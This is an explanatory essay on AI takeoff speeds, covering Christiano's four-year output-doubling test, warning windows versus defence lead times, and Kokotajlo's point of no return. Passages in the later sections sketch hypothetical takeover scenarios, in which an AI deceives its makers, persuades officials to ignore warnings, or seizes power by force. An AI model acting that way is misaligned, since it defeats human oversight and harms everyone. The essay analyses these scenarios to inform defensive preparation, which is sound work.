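# Continuous but fast AI takeoff, and whether it leaves time to prepare defences

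## What is a continuous but fast takeoff, and what does hardening mean?

An AI *takeoff* is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level usefulness to far beyond human ability. Definitions differ on when this period starts and ends. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom measures it from human-level machine intelligence to radical superintelligence. Tom Davidson, in a report on takeoff speeds for the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, measures it from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks (weighted by their economic value in 2020) to AI that could automate all of them. The same course of events might therefore count as a three-year takeoff under one definition and a one-year takeoff under the other.

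The length of a takeoff matters because patching software, building vaccine factories and passing laws all take time. Whether a takeoff leaves enough time depends on both whether progress jumps and how long the whole process takes, which writers on the subject often treat as the same question.

In a *discontinuous* takeoff, one project produces an AI far more capable than anything before it. In a *continuous* takeoff, each advance is only a little better than the last. Neither term specifies how long the takeoff lasts. From here on, a *fast* takeoff means one that ends within months or a very few years. A takeoff can be both continuous and fast, and the essay *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* treats that combination as a separate category.

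Progress can be both continuous and fast. Suppose a measure of AI capability doubles every four months. It grows by about 19% each month (a factor of 2^(1/4)), but it doubles three times a year, so it reaches 8 times its starting value after one year and 64 times after two. Someone who compared each month's best model only with the previous month's would see steady progress throughout.

If AI speeds up AI research, the doublings come faster. Suppose the first still takes four months but each later one takes 20% less time than the one before. The 64-fold rise then takes just under 15 months instead of 24, and by the sixth doubling the measure is growing about 70% a month. Whether that is still continuous depends on what one measures progress against. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, which sets out the assumptions behind Google DeepMind's safety work, Shah, Irpan and colleagues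 (2025) define continuity relative to inputs. By their definition, general capability makes no large jumps so long as computing power and research effort grow relatively gradually. They do not assume any limit on the rate of progress per month or year. They also find it plausible that automated research could set off a runaway feedback loop, which would leave "very little calendar time in which to notice and react" to problems.

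### How "slow" came to mean "continuous"

Bostrom classified takeoffs only by how long they take. According to the reading-group summary *Superintelligence 6*, he defined a slow takeoff as one that takes decades or centuries, a moderate one as months or years, and a fast one as minutes to days. He modelled the rate at which a system's intelligence grows as the effort that goes into improving it ("optimization power") divided by how hard it is to improve ("recalcitrance"). Past a certain point the AI itself supplies most of the effort, so the effort grows as the AI improves. Bostrom concluded that a fast or moderate takeoff was likely, though he did not exclude a slow one. *Superintelligence 6* finds the argument unconvincing, and says its most controversial step is the claim that heavy effort before that point would either produce explosive growth or bring the point close.

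A takeoff of six months or two years is therefore "moderate" in Bostrom's terms and fast in the sense used here.

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano gave the word "slow" a new meaning. In *Takeoff speeds*, Christiano (2018) contrasted "fast takeoff", a breakthrough within a small group, with "slow takeoff", a continuous acceleration that he thought more likely. He reasoned that a slightly worse version of something is easier to build than the thing itself, so someone will build a slightly worse AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly an AI that can do any intellectual work a person can) before anyone builds the real one, and the worse version will already transform the world. He defined a slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles over some four-year interval before it first doubles over a one-year interval. This doesn't have to take decades. An economy that doubled in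 four years and then again in one would meet the definition, though most people living through those five years would probably consider the change fast.

The label has misled people since. Raemon, a writer on the forum LessWrong, admitted in *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"* to having long assumed that a slow takeoff would take more calendar time, and worried that policy makers would make the same assumption and conclude that they had time. Raemon also weakly expected a continuous takeoff to be faster on average, because AI would contribute to AI development throughout, whereas in a sharp takeoff nobody seriously applies AI to that work until near the end. Scott Alexander made the same point in *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* with a graph on which the "slow" line is higher than the "fast" line at every point. He compared the situation to the face of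 Mount Everest, where each spot is barely higher than the spot a millimetre away, but which nobody would want to ski down.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who argued the other side of the debate with Christiano, disliked this way of talking. Christiano had used the heading "Slower takeoff means faster progress". Yudkowsky (2021) replied that slow-takeoff views usually put AI's large effects further from the present, even if they put them earlier relative to the arrival of superintelligence. He was right that the starting point matters. Raemon's argument is about how soon the whole process might end, counting from today. It does not show that the stretch from human-level AI to something far beyond it is shorter when progress is continuous, and a large enough leap would cross that stretch almost at once. The complaint about the word is still valid, though, because "continuous" alone doesn't specify whether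 people have months or decades.

### The balance-of-power argument

Many people who expect a continuous takeoff find this reassuring. They reason that if progress is gradual, the first AI both able and inclined to do enormous harm would be only slightly more capable than many others, whereas after a sudden leap it would have no such peers. Other companies and governments would be running those AIs, using some to guard networks and watch newer systems. Defenders would also have had practice, because weaker AIs would probably have tried something similar and failed. Any single AI would then face the combined strength of the others and lose.

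The argument has a hidden premise, which is that the defences are in place when people need them. A company may own an AI that can find every flaw in a hospital's software, but the hospital stays open to attack until someone has run the search, written the patches and installed them. Rifles improved by small steps over many decades, and armies that had them still defeated peoples who did not. (The argument also assumes that the other AIs are on the defenders' side, which is a separate problem and not a small one.)

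*Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* argues that a discontinuous takeoff is dangerous because capabilities could suddenly exceed the existing level of safety and governance, while a fast takeoff is dangerous because society has no time to work out a response or coordinate. It still favours continuity when takeoff is fast, because developers could then use each generation of AI to help make the next one safe.

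A continuous takeoff can also outrun its safeguards without any sudden event. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) writes the gap between AI capability and people's capacity to control it as a difference:

G(t) = C_AI(t) − C_control(t)

The gap G grows whenever the first term grows faster than the second, however smooth both curves are. This result is modest, and the paper presents it that way. It requires both quantities to be measured on a common fixed scale, which nobody has in practice, and a growing gap need not be large or dangerous. How much the gap grows depends on the difference between the two growth rates and how long that difference lasts.

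### Hardening

*Hardening* means changing the world, rather than the AI, to reduce the harm that a given AI capability can do. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, call this "adaptation", by analogy with climate policy, where people can build sea walls as well as cut emissions. They define it as reducing the expected damage from AI while holding fixed which capabilities exist and how far they have spread.

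Bernardi and colleagues describe how AI leads to harm in five steps: someone develops a capability, it spreads to users, someone uses it in a potentially harmful way, an initial harm occurs, and a wider impact follows. Training a model to refuse dangerous requests acts on the first step, and releasing it to a few customers before the general public acts on the second. They call such measures capability-modifying. Adaptation covers the last three steps. Their running example is a criminal who uses AI to write spear-phishing emails (fraudulent messages tailored to the recipient) to steal sensitive files from a company.

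- Avoidance makes the harmful use harder or more costly to attempt. The company could make the names and contact details of its staff harder to obtain.
- Defence takes the attempt as given and lowers the chance that it succeeds. The company could let only a handful of employees open the sensitive files, and then only with a colleague's approval.
- Remedy takes the initial harm as given and limits what follows. If the company makes arms and the thief means to sell its designs to a foreign state, it could keep some false and misleading documents on the same servers.

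The false documents have to be on the server before the thief is, so even a remedy can need preparation.

Bernardi and colleagues want adaptation alongside safer models, and they expect capability-modifying measures to cover less of the risk over time. Training GPT-3, OpenAI's large language model of 2020, cost an estimated $4.6 million or more in computing, and two years later the company Mosaic claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of that. As costs fall, more groups can train a given capability, and some of them will leave out the safeguards. Google DeepMind's plan also includes hardening. Among its measures against misuse, Shah and colleagues list using AI to strengthen society's defences, for instance by quickly patching vulnerabilities in critical infrastructure.

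Adaptation can be proactive, or it can be a reaction to harm that has already appeared. Reactive adaptation has often been very slow. Bernardi and colleagues point out that measures against smoking took decades even after people widely understood the harm. They worry that AI could create problems faster than society can implement solutions, and that some of the damage may be irreversible. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, from the research group Forethought, similarly argues that rapid AI progress would force decisions far faster than human institutions can normally make them, with no room for slow trial and error.

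### Window and lead time

Two durations turn this worry into something that one can check. The *window*, W, is the calendar time between a usable warning of a threat and the moment the threat can be carried out. The *lead time*, L, is the calendar time from the decision to build a defence until it protects people. A defence begun at the warning arrives in time only if

L ≤ W

Each threat has its own window and each defence its own lead time. A warning is usable if it is specific enough for someone to act on, which rules out a general sense that AI is getting better. L runs all the way to protection, so a patch that the vendor has released and the hospital has not installed is still unfinished. If officials argue for three months before deciding, those three months come out of W. *Pre-positioning*, which means building or stockpiling a defence before the threat appears, works in the other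 direction, since part of L has already passed when the warning comes. And the condition is necessary without being sufficient, because a defence can arrive on time and fail. (The AI policy researcher Helen Toner uses "adaptation buffer" for a related interval, which ends when a dangerous capability becomes widely available.)

The doubling example shows how continuity and speed each affect W. Suppose a threat becomes feasible at some level of the capability measure, and people get a usable warning when models reach a quarter of that level. The measure must then double twice more, so W is twice the doubling time. More generally, if the warning comes at 1/k of the dangerous level and the doubling time T stays constant, W = T × log₂(k). The figures below are illustrative and assume a defence that takes a year to build.

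| Course of progress | W | The one-year defence |
|---|---|---|
| Continuous, doubling every two years | 48 months | ready 36 months early |
| Continuous, doubling every four months | 8 months | 4 months late |
| A leap from the warning level to the dangerous level | about 0 | 12 months late |

Continuity guarantees a window, and the speed of progress determines its length. In the middle row, the window is too short even though progress never jumps. Releasing a model in stages can lengthen W when the people who would misuse it are outsiders waiting for access, which is one reason Bernardi and colleagues recommend staged release.

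*Redefining Fast Takeoff*, an essay that grew out of a 2019 summer programme for AI safety researchers, proposes measuring takeoff by how much useful work people can do during it instead of by calendar time. If AI made every computer scientist 100 times as effective, people might do as much safety research in a short takeoff as they would previously have done in a long one. One commenter objected that nobody knows how much work safety requires, so it is hard to say whether a takeoff allows enough. The underlying point is still sound, and in the terms above it means that AI will shorten L. The reduction will vary between defences. An AI might find a software flaw in minutes, but people testing a vaccine still have to wait for their volunteers' immune systems to respond.

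## What does the four-year doubling test measure?

Christiano's definition of a slow takeoff requires "a complete 4 year interval in which world output doubles" before the first one-year doubling, and he predicted that this would happen. He also predicted that an eight-year doubling would come before a two-year doubling. The definition has the advantage that anyone with good figures for gross world product (GWP, the world's total economic output in a year) could check afterwards whether events had met it. Christiano called a takeoff that fails the four-year test "fast", however many years it lasts, so it is clearer to say that a world passes or fails the test.

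Output that doubles over n years grows by an average of 2^(1/n) − 1 a year. That is about 19% a year for a four-year doubling and 100% for a one-year doubling. For the companion pair, an eight-year and a two-year doubling, the rates are about 9% and 41%. World output now doubles roughly every 25 years, according to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Scott Alexander's April 2022 account of the debate, which is a little under 3% a year. To pass the test, the world economy would have to average more than six times its current growth rate for four years before it doubled in a single year.

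### Why Christiano expected the world to pass

Christiano chose economic output because he thought its growth was a good indicator of AI's other effects, including large military advantages. He guessed that AI would raise growth to something like 50% a year before raising it to 100%, and that the gap would be years rather than months or decades. On the opposing view, as he described it, growth goes from 3% a year to 3,000% without stopping at 30%. If he was right, AI would already have made the world strange, and most people would already be alarmed, by the time overwhelmingly powerful AI arrived.

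Christiano's main argument was that slightly worse versions of a technology come first. He thought this had an excellent historical record, with nuclear weapons as the biggest exception. Yudkowsky replied in their published debate (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021) that precursors always exist and often have almost no effect. He gave the example that an hour before the first nuclear pile went critical, there was a pile that was almost critical. Similarly, chimpanzees have perhaps 95% of the human brain's design but nothing like 10% of the human effect on the world.

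Christiano responded to the chimpanzee comparison by arguing that evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for skill at science or technology, so a small change could greatly improve those skills. AI companies, he argued, do try to make their products useful, and would already have made any easy change that greatly improved them. Yudkowsky replied that human evolution still shows that a small change in design can bring competence in many fields at once, and that Christiano had given no reason why AI researchers would find such a change only after the economy had taken four years to double. Alexander came away thinking that the chimpanzee comparison should not carry much weight. That seems right, since it is a single case and the two men disagree about what evolution was optimising.

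Christiano's essay *Hyperbolic growth* uses the economist Brad DeLong's estimates to list how long world output took to double. The doubling that ended in the year 1000 took 1,000 years, the one that ended in 1860 took 100, and the one that ended in 1975 took 15. The next took 20 years, and the one after that was taking longer still. He thought acceleration would eventually resume, and sketched a future in which successive doublings take 20, 10, 5, 2 and 1 years, though he had little idea whether it would start in 2025, 2045 or 2075. That sequence passes the test because, if growth is steady within each doubling, output completes a four-year doubling about 16 months before the one-year doubling begins.

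A reader of the essay pointed out that the world economy had doubled three times since 1965 while its growth rate fell from about 6% a year to about 3.5%. Before then, growth had always sped up over three doublings. The recent record therefore gives little reason to expect growth to accelerate again, and Christiano's case depends on AI causing it to.

### A smooth path that fails

The argument from slightly worse versions supports continuity, but continuity is not enough to pass the test. The test requires a full four-year period in which output doubles, and growth can accelerate smoothly through every intermediate rate without staying near any of them for long.

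The simplest way to see this is with an economy whose growth rate rises as it gets bigger. Coefficient Giving's *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, from the funder formerly called Open Philanthropy, gives the intuition: a larger world economy has more capacity to innovate, and might therefore double faster. One formula for such growth is

Y = C(T − t)^(−1/b)

where Y is output, t is the date, C sets the scale and T is the date at which the formula gives infinite output. The number b measures how sharply growth accelerates. Each doubling of output multiplies the growth rate by 2^b, so with b = 1 an economy twice as large grows twice as fast, and as b approaches zero the curve approaches ordinary exponential growth. No real economy could follow the formula all the way to T. Before T, though, the curve has no jumps or kinks.

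Suppose a doubling starts when a time s remains until T. Output has doubled once the remaining time has shrunk to s·2^(−b), so the doubling takes

s(1 − 2^(−b))

and the next doubling takes 2^(−b) times as long. To find when the four-year doubling starts, set this expression equal to 4, which gives s = 4/(1 − 2^(−b)). It ends when 4·2^(−b)/(1 − 2^(−b)) years remain. By the same reasoning the one-year doubling starts when 1/(1 − 2^(−b)) years remain. Subtracting gives the gap between the end of the four-year doubling and the start of the one-year doubling:

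gap = (4·2^(−b) − 1)/(1 − 2^(−b)) years

With b = 1 the gap is two years. Output doubles over four years, growing by 14%, 17%, 20% and 25%. It then grows by 33% and 50% in the two years of the gap, and by 100% in the year after. With b = 2 the gap is zero, so the one-year doubling starts as soon as the four-year doubling ends. With b above 2 the gap is negative, meaning the one-year doubling starts before any four-year doubling has finished. The world then fails the test even though output never jumps.

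| b | Length of each doubling compared with the one before | From the end of the four-year doubling to the start of the one-year doubling | From the end of the four-year doubling to the end of the one-year doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 71% | 6.2 years | 7.2 years |
| 0.75 | 59% | 3.4 years | 4.4 years |
| 1 | 50% | 2 years | 3 years |
| 1.5 | 35% | 8 months | 20 months |
| 2 | 25% | 0 | 1 year |
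| 3 | 12.5% | −7 months | 5 months |

A takeoff that passes the test can also leave very little time. Suppose a government waits to see output double in four years before it starts on a defence. It then has two years until the one-year doubling begins if b = 1, and eight months if b = 1.5. If it started after the first year of 14% growth instead, it would have five years with b = 1, although it couldn't yet know which curve it was on.

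Past economic growth gives some indication of b. *Historical economic growth trends*, from AI Impacts, a project that researches the future of AI, used DeLong's estimates to compare the size of the world economy with its growth. Each time the economy doubled, the absolute amount of growth per year rose by a factor of between 2^1.5 and 2^1.75, compared with 2 under exponential growth. The growth *rate* therefore rose by a factor of 2^0.5 to 2^0.75, which puts b between 0.5 and 0.75. With b in that range, the world would pass the test with between 3.4 and 6.2 years to spare, and would fail only if b were roughly three to four times as large.

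That margin is less comforting than it looks. AI Impacts also found that growth fell well behind the trend during the twentieth century, and that the acceleration reversed over the last fifty years of the data. *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* reports that a model of this kind may stop predicting hyperbolic growth (the form in the formula above) when more recent data are used to estimate one of its key parameters. It also suggests that the model may overstate how much innovation contributed to growth before modern times. All these estimates describe economies in which people did the inventing. If AI systems take over research and companies can copy them at will, the old value of b might be too high or too low.

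### Before the one-year doubling starts, or before it ends?

Christiano's wording leaves some room for interpretation. A four-year interval could come "before" a one-year interval by finishing before the shorter one starts, which is the strict reading, or merely by finishing before the shorter one ends, which is the loose reading. The table gives both results. On the strict reading the smooth path fails whenever b is above 2. On the loose reading it always passes, because the time between the two endings is

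3·2^(−b)/(1 − 2^(−b)) years

which is positive for every positive b.

This is because the four-year interval that ends with the first one-year doubling also includes the three years before it. If output grew during those three years, it more than doubled over the full four. Output must then have exactly doubled over some slightly earlier four-year interval, unless it jumped instantly.

The loose reading therefore rules out almost nothing. Yudkowsky expected growth to stay at about 5% a year until the end. He was happy to argue that no four-year doubling would come first, if an AI transforming the solar system over a few days counted as the first one-year doubling. But even that scenario would pass the test on the loose reading. After four years of 5% growth, output needs to rise only another 1.65-fold to complete a four-year doubling, while after one year it needs to rise about another 1.9-fold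 to complete a one-year doubling. The four-year doubling would finish first, perhaps by hours. The strict reading is the useful one because Yudkowsky's scenario and Christiano's would both pass on the loose reading.

On Metaculus, a forecasting site that pools its users' predictions, *Will a 8-year gross world product doubling complete before a 2-year doubling* (2022), a loosely worded version of the companion test, stood at 61% with only 45 forecasters. *Will there be a complete 4 year interval in which world output* (2018), which keeps Christiano's own wording of the four-year test, stood at 57% with 221 forecasters in April 2025.

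Any world that passes the test contains a four-year doubling, so the chance of passing before 2050 cannot be higher than the chance of a four-year doubling before 2050. Yet in October 2025 the forecast for the test was still 57%, while the forecast for WilliamKiely's 2020 question, *Will there be a 4 year interval in which world output doubles* before 2050, was only 43%. Perhaps the forecasters on the test were answering as if explosive growth of some kind were certain and only its shape were in doubt. They were also a larger group than the forecasters on WilliamKiely's question, and not necessarily the same people.

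### Has world output ever failed the test?

Christiano meant his threshold to lie beyond any plausible precedent. AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* (2020) checked whether it does. It used the general form of the test, which replaces one year with n and four years with 4n, because nobody expects to find a one-year doubling in the past. It took estimates of GWP from Wikipedia, mostly from DeLong's 1998 dataset. For each date, it calculated how long output had taken to double, then looked for an earlier doubling that took at most four times as long and had finished before the later one began, as the strict reading of the test requires.

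AI Impacts found two apparent exceptions:

- Between 4000 BC and 3000 BC output doubled in 1,000 years, though it had never before doubled in as few as 4,000.
- Between 10,000 BC and 4000 BC output doubled in 6,000 years, with no record of an earlier doubling in as few as 24,000. This period includes the beginning of agriculture, around 9000 BC.

The period after 1300 was also nearly an exception. Output doubled in 300 years, though it had not doubled in the previous 1,200. It does not count as an exception because output had doubled within the 1,200 years ending in 1200, before declining. AI Impacts considered this a different kind of case, since part of the growth after 1300 was recovery. The Industrial Revolution is not on the list.

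There are reasons to doubt the two exceptions. No one recorded world output in 4000 BC, so DeLong estimated it from population estimates and crude estimates of output per person. A doubling that early therefore mostly reflects a doubling in estimated population. The older exception also depends on a period of prehistory with very few data points. Late in that period, output took 15,000 years to grow by $0.6 billion, and a doubling required growth of $1.8 billion. AI Impacts reasoned that this would take about 45,000 years at a constant pace, and longer if growth had been speeding up, so an earlier doubling within 24,000 years seemed unlikely. The economist Robin Hanson has disputed the population figures from before 10,000 BC. According to a note from May 2020, the spreadsheet behind the check was also temporarily wrong.

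When someone pointed out the exceptions to Christiano, he accepted that he had been wrong about precedent, but he was sceptical of the numbers and suspected that later revisions would make the accelerations less sharp. He may be right. Still, the exceptions fall around the adoption of farming, one of the few changes regularly compared with advanced AI, so history doesn't rule out a failure of the test. However, people living through the farming transition had centuries to adjust. The test compares the lengths of two doublings, and it concerns a period of only a few years when the shorter doubling takes one year.

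### Christiano's own odds

Christiano gave a 30% chance that the world would fail the test when he published it in 2018, and Alexander reported about one in three in April 2022. In a later comment on the essay *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast*, Christiano raised this to 40–50%, with almost all of that probability on worlds quite close to the boundary. He gave less than 10% to scenarios of near-instant "teleportation" to a transformed world, and said this figure had kept falling.

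The essay argued that AI might have little effect on GDP until it was about to become transformative, even if the technology itself progressed slowly. Christiano answered with an example in which AI can replace people perfectly, so that world output is AI output plus human output, and AI output triples every year. The first one-year doubling then starts when AI output equals human output, because a year later AI produces three units for every one that people produce, and the total has gone from two units to four. In the four years before that doubling starts, AI output grows from almost nothing to the level of human output, and human output grows a little too. The economy therefore more than doubles in the four years before the first one-year doubling starts, so the world passes the test.

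If human output grows at 3% a year and AI output triples every year, the world narrowly passes the test, because total output rises about 2.2-fold in the four years before the one-year doubling starts. If AI output quadruples every year instead, the one-year doubling starts sooner, when AI output is about half of human output. Total output has then risen about 1.7-fold in the preceding four years, which is less than a doubling, so the world fails. AI output grows at a constant rate in both cases, with no jumps.

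The companion eight-year test is harder to pass on this model. With AI output tripling every year, the first two-year doubling starts when AI output is only about 13% of human output. The economy has grown only about 1.4-fold in the preceding eight years, so this path fails the eight-year test even though it passes the four-year one. On the earlier curve, Y = C(T − t)^(−1/b), the two tests always give the same result, because the gap for the companion pair is exactly twice as long and reaches zero at the same value of b.

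Christiano thought that AI output was probably growing more than threefold a year when he wrote the comment, which on this model would mean failing the test. He expected several things to make takeoff slower than in the model. People and AI systems produce more together than they would separately, because each does work the other can't. One source of this is the difference in the length of tasks each can handle, and he thought there was perhaps a 30% chance that it alone would make the world pass the test clearly. Building computers and running large experiments also take time and capital, so doubling the number of researchers would not double research output. And investment in AI could not keep growing so quickly once it had reached tens or hundreds of billions of dollars.

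Other considerations pointed the other way. Most AI systems might work on AI research, while only a small minority of people do, so AI progress could accelerate once AI output matched that of millions of people, long before it matched that of billions. The economic return to running more AI systems was also very small at the time. He expected it to rise, which could make AI's contribution to output accelerate on the way to transformative AI.

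Christiano thought the biggest uncertainty was how much revenue general AI would earn before it became transformative. If revenue reached tens of trillions of dollars a year, he thought the takeoff would very likely pass the test. If it reached only tens or hundreds of billions, the result would depend heavily on how one valued speculative investments in AI. For example, an AI company might spend a year having its systems design better systems and sell almost nothing. Counting only its sales would show little growth, but pricing that research like any other skilled work might show a boom. Christiano thought it fairly likely that the same takeoff would pass the test by some of these measures of output and fail it by others.

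## Can AI become dangerous before economic growth speeds up?

Christiano based his test on world output because he expected output to reflect AI's other effects, including military ones. If he is right, an economic boom will warn people before AI can overwhelm them. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster, disputes this, and thinks that growth may speed up only when it is too late to act on the warning. (He later co-wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems take over AI research and soon far surpass people.)

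According to Kokotajlo, preparation depends on the *point of no return*, when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risk from AI. It could come long before any visible catastrophe, for instance on the day a company finishes training a dangerous system or puts it into use. People will probably lose this influence gradually rather than in a single day.

Faster growth and a point of no return would both be effects of more capable AI. Kokotajlo considered other things that might speed up growth, such as fusion power and space mining, and thought them unlikely to do so within twenty years. But the capabilities that raise growth need not be the ones that bring about a point of no return, and each set takes its own time to have its effect. Suppose the growth-raising capabilities arrive at date c_G and take d_G years to show up in output, while the dangerous ones arrive at date c_P and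 take d_P years to do their damage. The point of no return comes first if

c_P + d_P < c_G + d_G

If AI takes five years to spread through the economy but only one year to bring about a point of no return, after which people can't regain control, then the point of no return comes before growth speeds up, even if the dangerous capabilities arrive three years after the useful ones. This can happen without a jump in capability. Kokotajlo concluded that anyone who expects the two events to coincide must show that the capabilities are closely related and that the delays are similar. He thought the point of no return was reasonably likely to come first, but allowed that it might come at the same time as the growth or years later.

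Most of his reasons for expecting a short d_P are about scale. To speed up the whole economy, AI has to be cheaper than people in many jobs, and companies have to design products, test them and build factories. But a political faction could gain power with the help of a single AI that costs a million dollars a day to run. Conquest can also be quick. Hernán Cortés conquered Mexico in two years. An AI with bad aims might not even need conquest if it could persuade officials to keep ignoring the people who warn about it, when many respected experts were already telling them that the safety method had worked.

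Some of his scenarios involve no AI with aims of its own. A company that dismisses the risk could use its AI systems to win the public argument about it. AI persuasion could damage public debate so badly that governing AI became much harder. Rival superpowers might also keep their best AI to themselves, so that growth stayed ordinary even though the technology to raise it existed.

Kokotajlo presented these possibilities as a brainstorm. A longer list makes it more likely that at least one comes true, but someone could also write a long list of ways for growth to come early. The point about scale is the most convincing because it follows from the definition of world output. Output is the sum of what everyone produces, so it changes noticeably only when very many people change how they work, while a few people with one system can do serious harm.

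### European conquest as a precedent

Kokotajlo's historical example is European empire. By 1700 European powers directly ruled most of the Americas, the Philippines and the East Indies, and their ships and forts dominated the oceans. The Industrial Revolution is usually dated from 1760, and world output did not start growing much faster until about 1850. In the year 1000 nobody could have said which part of the world would come to dominate the rest. Kokotajlo thought that by 1700 the answer was fairly clear and that non-Europeans could do little to change it.

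One critic replied that growth in the leading countries was already extraordinary by 1700. The United Kingdom's population, a rough stand-in for output then, grew 0.14% a year from 1000 to 1500, 0.39% from 1500 to 1700, and 0.76% from 1700 to 1820. World population had grown less than 0.1% a year before 1500. Kokotajlo accepted that his example supported his argument less than he had thought. He also agreed that output in the most advanced countries is a better measure than world output, since growth would presumably speed up there first.

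Even so, the critic's version gives little warning. Scaled to the present, it has American output doubling in 15 years and then again in 7. A cautious observer would not accept that growth had entered a new phase until the end of the seven-year doubling, when the world would already have been visibly strange for years.

### Defining takeoff without output

Kokotajlo wanted to define a slow takeoff by the conditions that make it safer. He looked at the period leading up to the first major potential point of no return, and called a takeoff slower the more fully it met five conditions:

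- Warning shots: smaller failures come before catastrophic ones, and people can learn from them.
- Heterogeneity: the AIs that matter are of different kinds, and not, for example, all adapted copies of one model.
- Risk awareness: far more people are worried about AI.
- Multipolarity: many projects share in the progress, so a few do not hold all of it.
- Craziness: the world is already strange, with many important changes happening fast.

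He admitted that this definition has no precise criteria. Two people could therefore live through the same year and disagree about how crazy it was. But the conditions bear more directly on defence than output does. A warning shot can start the window W, and if every important AI is a copy of the same model, one flaw may affect them all.

A takeoff can be slow by Kokotajlo's definition and still fail the four-year test. In one scenario, companies need several years to deploy each new technology widely enough to affect output. Weaker AI systems are already very profitable and everyone is alarmed, which makes the takeoff slow by his definition. But an AI that deceives its makers needs much less time to neutralise its opponents than the economy needs to absorb the earlier inventions. The point of no return therefore passes while growth is still normal, and growth later jumps from 3% a year to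 300% without a period of around 30% growth in between.

In the other scenario, a government partners with a leading technology company, takes over the country's main computing centres and builds a human-level AI that costs $10,000 per hour of thought. The AI is poor at handling objects but good at science and at predicting people, and it soon neutralises its opponents. The economy changes only gradually because the AI is so expensive and because restrictions and a shortage of computers hold it back. World output doubles in four years before it doubles in one, which meets the test, but only some time after the point of no return.

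### Would products reach the market first?

According to Kokotajlo's account of a later conversation, Christiano still expected growth to speed up before the point of no return, because companies would develop AI products much faster than past products. They could then deploy each generation, and get economic value from it, in the months or years before a substantially better one arrived. In the notation above, d_G shrinks as AI improves. Christiano had similarly argued in his original essay that because today's AI is slow to deploy and very powerful AI will be quick to deploy, there will be AI in between that takes an intermediate time.

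Yudkowsky thought that regulation and institutional inertia would keep d_G long until the end. In their debate, he and Christiano discussed vaccines. Researchers could already design a vaccine in a day, but approval took years, so designing one in an hour would change almost nothing. Yudkowsky argued that aircraft, medical technology and housing have the same problem, and that only an improvement large enough to get round the rules would have much effect. He imagined that the company whose AI ended the world could have used the same technology to build a true self-driving car, but that regulators would not have approved the car until a few years after the world ended.

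Christiano answered that AI could help to make many things, including factories, solar panels, robots, semiconductors and power lines. Some governments might prevent people from building them, but he thought it unlikely that every government would. This is a good reply to the strongest form of Yudkowsky's claim, since one large permissive economy would be enough to raise global growth. It is a weaker reply to Kokotajlo, whose argument would hold even if growth sped up soon after AI became dangerous.

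Christiano thought it very likely that world output would grow by 10% in some year before a catastrophe, though he added that this "might be too late to be helpful". Yudkowsky said that such growth would look like the start of Christiano's forecast coming true, if AI had clearly caused it and it was not just a recovery from a pandemic. They struggled to turn this into a bet, because ordinary growth fits both views until the last moment and Yudkowsky could win only once the world had ended. A year of 3% growth is therefore poor evidence that AI is still far from dangerous.

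### Why output lags behind capability

Deployment takes time even when a technology works. Firms have to connect it to their systems, check its results and reassign work, and in some industries they also need a regulator's approval. Air traffic control still depends on equipment from the middle of the twentieth century, even though everyone involved can see the problems the delay causes.

Adoption can also reduce measured productivity before raising it, a pattern that economists call the productivity J-curve. Steam engines, electric dynamos and computers all required firms to reorganise, which took people away from making things to sell. Suppose a firm of 100 equally productive people assigns 10 to rebuild its procedures around AI for a year. Its output falls by 10% that year, even if the new procedures later raise output by 30%. National accounts miss much of the value of this work because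 they mostly record training and reorganisation as costs rather than investment. Measured productivity might therefore dip slightly just before an economy starts to grow much faster.

Physical bottlenecks also limit how much AI can raise output. Building a house, for example, requires land, materials and equipment, which no amount of thinking can replace. In a growth model used in Tom Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report*, output rises only about fourfold when cognitive work increases without limit but physical capital and technology stay fixed. Going from 100 billion human-level AIs to a trillion might raise output by much less than a factor of two. A fourfold rise would still be the largest boom in history, so these bottlenecks cannot by themselves keep growth at 3%. But they can hide the later stages of a takeoff, when capability continues to rise steeply but output no longer does.

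Price indices also obscure some of AI's progress. Statisticians measure real output by adjusting for the price of a basket of goods. Suppose the basket costs $100, half of it for things AI can make cheaper and half for things it cannot. If AI makes its half 10 times cheaper, the basket costs $55 and the same income buys 1.8 times as much. If AI makes its half 10,000 times cheaper, the basket costs just over $50 and the same income buys twice as much. The extra thousandfold improvement adds only about 10% to measured output. Statistical agencies update their baskets, so actual figures would differ, but when people spend a smaller share of their income on a good as it gets cheaper, its weight falls and further price cuts count for less. Yet if the good is the search for software flaws, a further thousandfold price drop would matter a great deal to anyone defending a network.

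### Capability, impact and diffusion

Davidson deals with the lag by distinguishing *capability takeoff* from *impact takeoff*. Capability takeoff speed is how quickly AI systems improve as they collectively approach and pass human intelligence. Impact takeoff speed is how quickly AI goes from having a significant effect on the world, which he puts at about $5 trillion a year of added output, to having a transformative one, such as a tenfold increase in the growth rate. He considers impact more important but harder to forecast.

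AI's capabilities can take off faster than its impact on the world, or more slowly. If regulation and safety concerns hold back AI's use and ease only over decades, capabilities could take off quickly while impact takes off slowly. If more advanced systems are quicker to adopt, impact can catch up suddenly. Davidson's extreme case is Yudkowsky's scenario, in which AI has almost no economic effect until a misaligned system takes power by force.

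Davidson measures the takeoff in economic impact as the time annual growth takes to rise from 5% to 20%. His figures show that, apart from the rebound from the pandemic in 2021, annual growth in world output last exceeded 5% in 2006, and its five-year average last did so in 1974. Growth above 5% that did not follow a war or disaster would therefore be a notable signal. He nevertheless relies mainly on capability measures, partly because economic signs "may only appear long after dangerous capabilities are developed". He also points out that impact can take off at different speeds in different domains. A takeoff in hacking could end before one in construction begins.

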